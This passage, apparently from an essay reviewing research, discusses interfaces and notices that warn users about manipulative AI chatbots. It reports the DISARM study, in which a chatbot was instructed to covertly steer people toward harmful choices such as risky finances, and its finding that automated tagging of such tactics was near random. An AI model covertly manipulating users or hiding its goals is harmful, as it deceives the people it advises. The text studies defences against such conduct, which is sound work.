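Another approach is to point out tactics as a system uses them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that contains a manipulative tactic, showing whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the phrase,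 names the tactic, and explains how it may affect her and which hidden goal it may serve. She can also view a summary of the whole conversation, designed like a nutrition label.

The results cover 488 people in the US who asked a chatbot based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice. It had instructions to steer everyone towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half had DISARM, and the others had an ordinary chat window.

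People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People also agreed less that the chatbot had good intentions when they had DISARM (3.5 out of 7) than when they didn't (5.0). DISARM's tags affected whether people planned to follow the advice less than they affected what people thought of the chatbot's honesty.

Most people didn't use their new knowledge to accuse the chatbot of anything. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM, including those sent before the first warning. About 40% contained no resistance, 28% disputed the chatbot's claims and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People seem to find it more natural to quietly give advice less weight than to confront an adviser, even when the adviser is a machine.

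DISARM would be hard to use elsewhere mainly because its tags came from the manipulative chatbot itself. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A browser tool that warned people about someone else's chatbot would have to recognise tactics from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so its tags would be close to random.

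Smith and colleagues did not test DISARM on an honest chatbot. Everyone in the experiment was better off ignoring the advice, so the results can't show whether the tags made people more discerning or just more likely to dismiss any advice. Both groups trusted AI assistants in general less by the end, after they had learned what the chatbot was doing. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the tags.

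### Whether the lost influence was objectionable

The full notice in the UK experiment removed 6.8 points of the chatbot's influence, about half, and left 6.3. Influence that disappears when people learn its purpose presumably depended on their ignorance, which is what philosophers such as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum find objectionable in manipulation. On this view, the lost points were never a legitimate gain for the campaign, but the remaining points are hard to object to as hidden influence.

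People can reject good arguments because they dislike someone trying to persuade them. If a notice on a vaccine chatbot leads a father to ignore accurate information about measles, the notice has harmed his child. Disclosure would also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, because a charity that discloses everything could lose half its effect, and a fraud can avoid that loss by disclosing nothing.

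A simple calculation shows how large a discount can be justified. Suppose a voter thinks a policy equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 70% of the facts about it look favourable, and if it is bad, 40% do. She hears one favourable fact from a neutral source that picked it at random. The probability that the policy is good is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 64%

Now suppose the source is a campaign that looked at three facts and would report a favourable one if it found any. It would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 if the policy is good and 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 if it is bad, so the probability that the policy is good is only

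0.973 / (0.973 + 0.784) ≈ 55%

The fact is true in both cases, but it should move her by 14 points when a neutral source reports it and by only 5 when the campaign does. If she mistakes the campaign for a neutral source, she will move too far, and a notice that corrects the mistake should remove more than half of the effect. But if the notice makes her ignore the fact altogether, she won't make the 5-point shift that the evidence justifies.

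A large drop in persuasion therefore doesn't show that people are judging the arguments unfairly. There was a further reason for caution in the UK experiment, because the same fact-heavy instruction had made earlier models less accurate. The average could still hide opposite mistakes, with some participants ignoring the notice and others ignoring the arguments.

The calculation applies to facts that represent a larger body of evidence. If the listener can check every step of an argument, such as the solution to a logic puzzle, the argument is equally good whoever offers it, so a disclosure notice shouldn't weaken it.

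### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would combine the full notice with questions that have right answers, such as those used by Jones and colleagues. The chatbot would argue for the right answer with half of the participants and the wrong answer with the other half, and half of each group would see the notice. If the notice helps people judge arguments, it should reduce persuasion toward wrong answers much more than persuasion toward right ones, and people who see it should end up more accurate. If it only makes them stubborn, both kinds of persuasion should fall by about the same amount.

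Such an experiment is feasible. With 500 people in each of the four groups and answers as varied as those in the UK experiment, researchers could estimate the difference between the two reductions to within about 3.4 points. The same design would work for DISARM, with an honest chatbot, a manipulative one, and a few deliberately false tags.

Political questions have no agreed correct answers, so they need a different standard. Researchers could give one group the best case from both sides and several days to check it, then test whether other participants end up closer to that group's opinions when they see a disclosure notice than when they don't. If the notice moved them further away, it would be making them discount the message too much.

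Researchers should also test the parts of the notice separately. If most of the effect comes from telling people that the chatbot was ordered to conceal its goal, they are reacting to secrecy, and a campaign can avoid the loss by being open. If telling them only that the chatbot is meant to persuade them has the same effect, they may be discounting advocacy in general.

Giving the same notice about a human campaigner would help show whether distrust of machines is a prejudice. If people discounted the human's message just as much, that would suggest a general wariness of persuaders, and their distrust of machines would be hard to call a prejudice. If they discounted only the machine's message, although its words and purpose were the same, Stock and colleagues would have a much better case for calling that distrust a prejudice.
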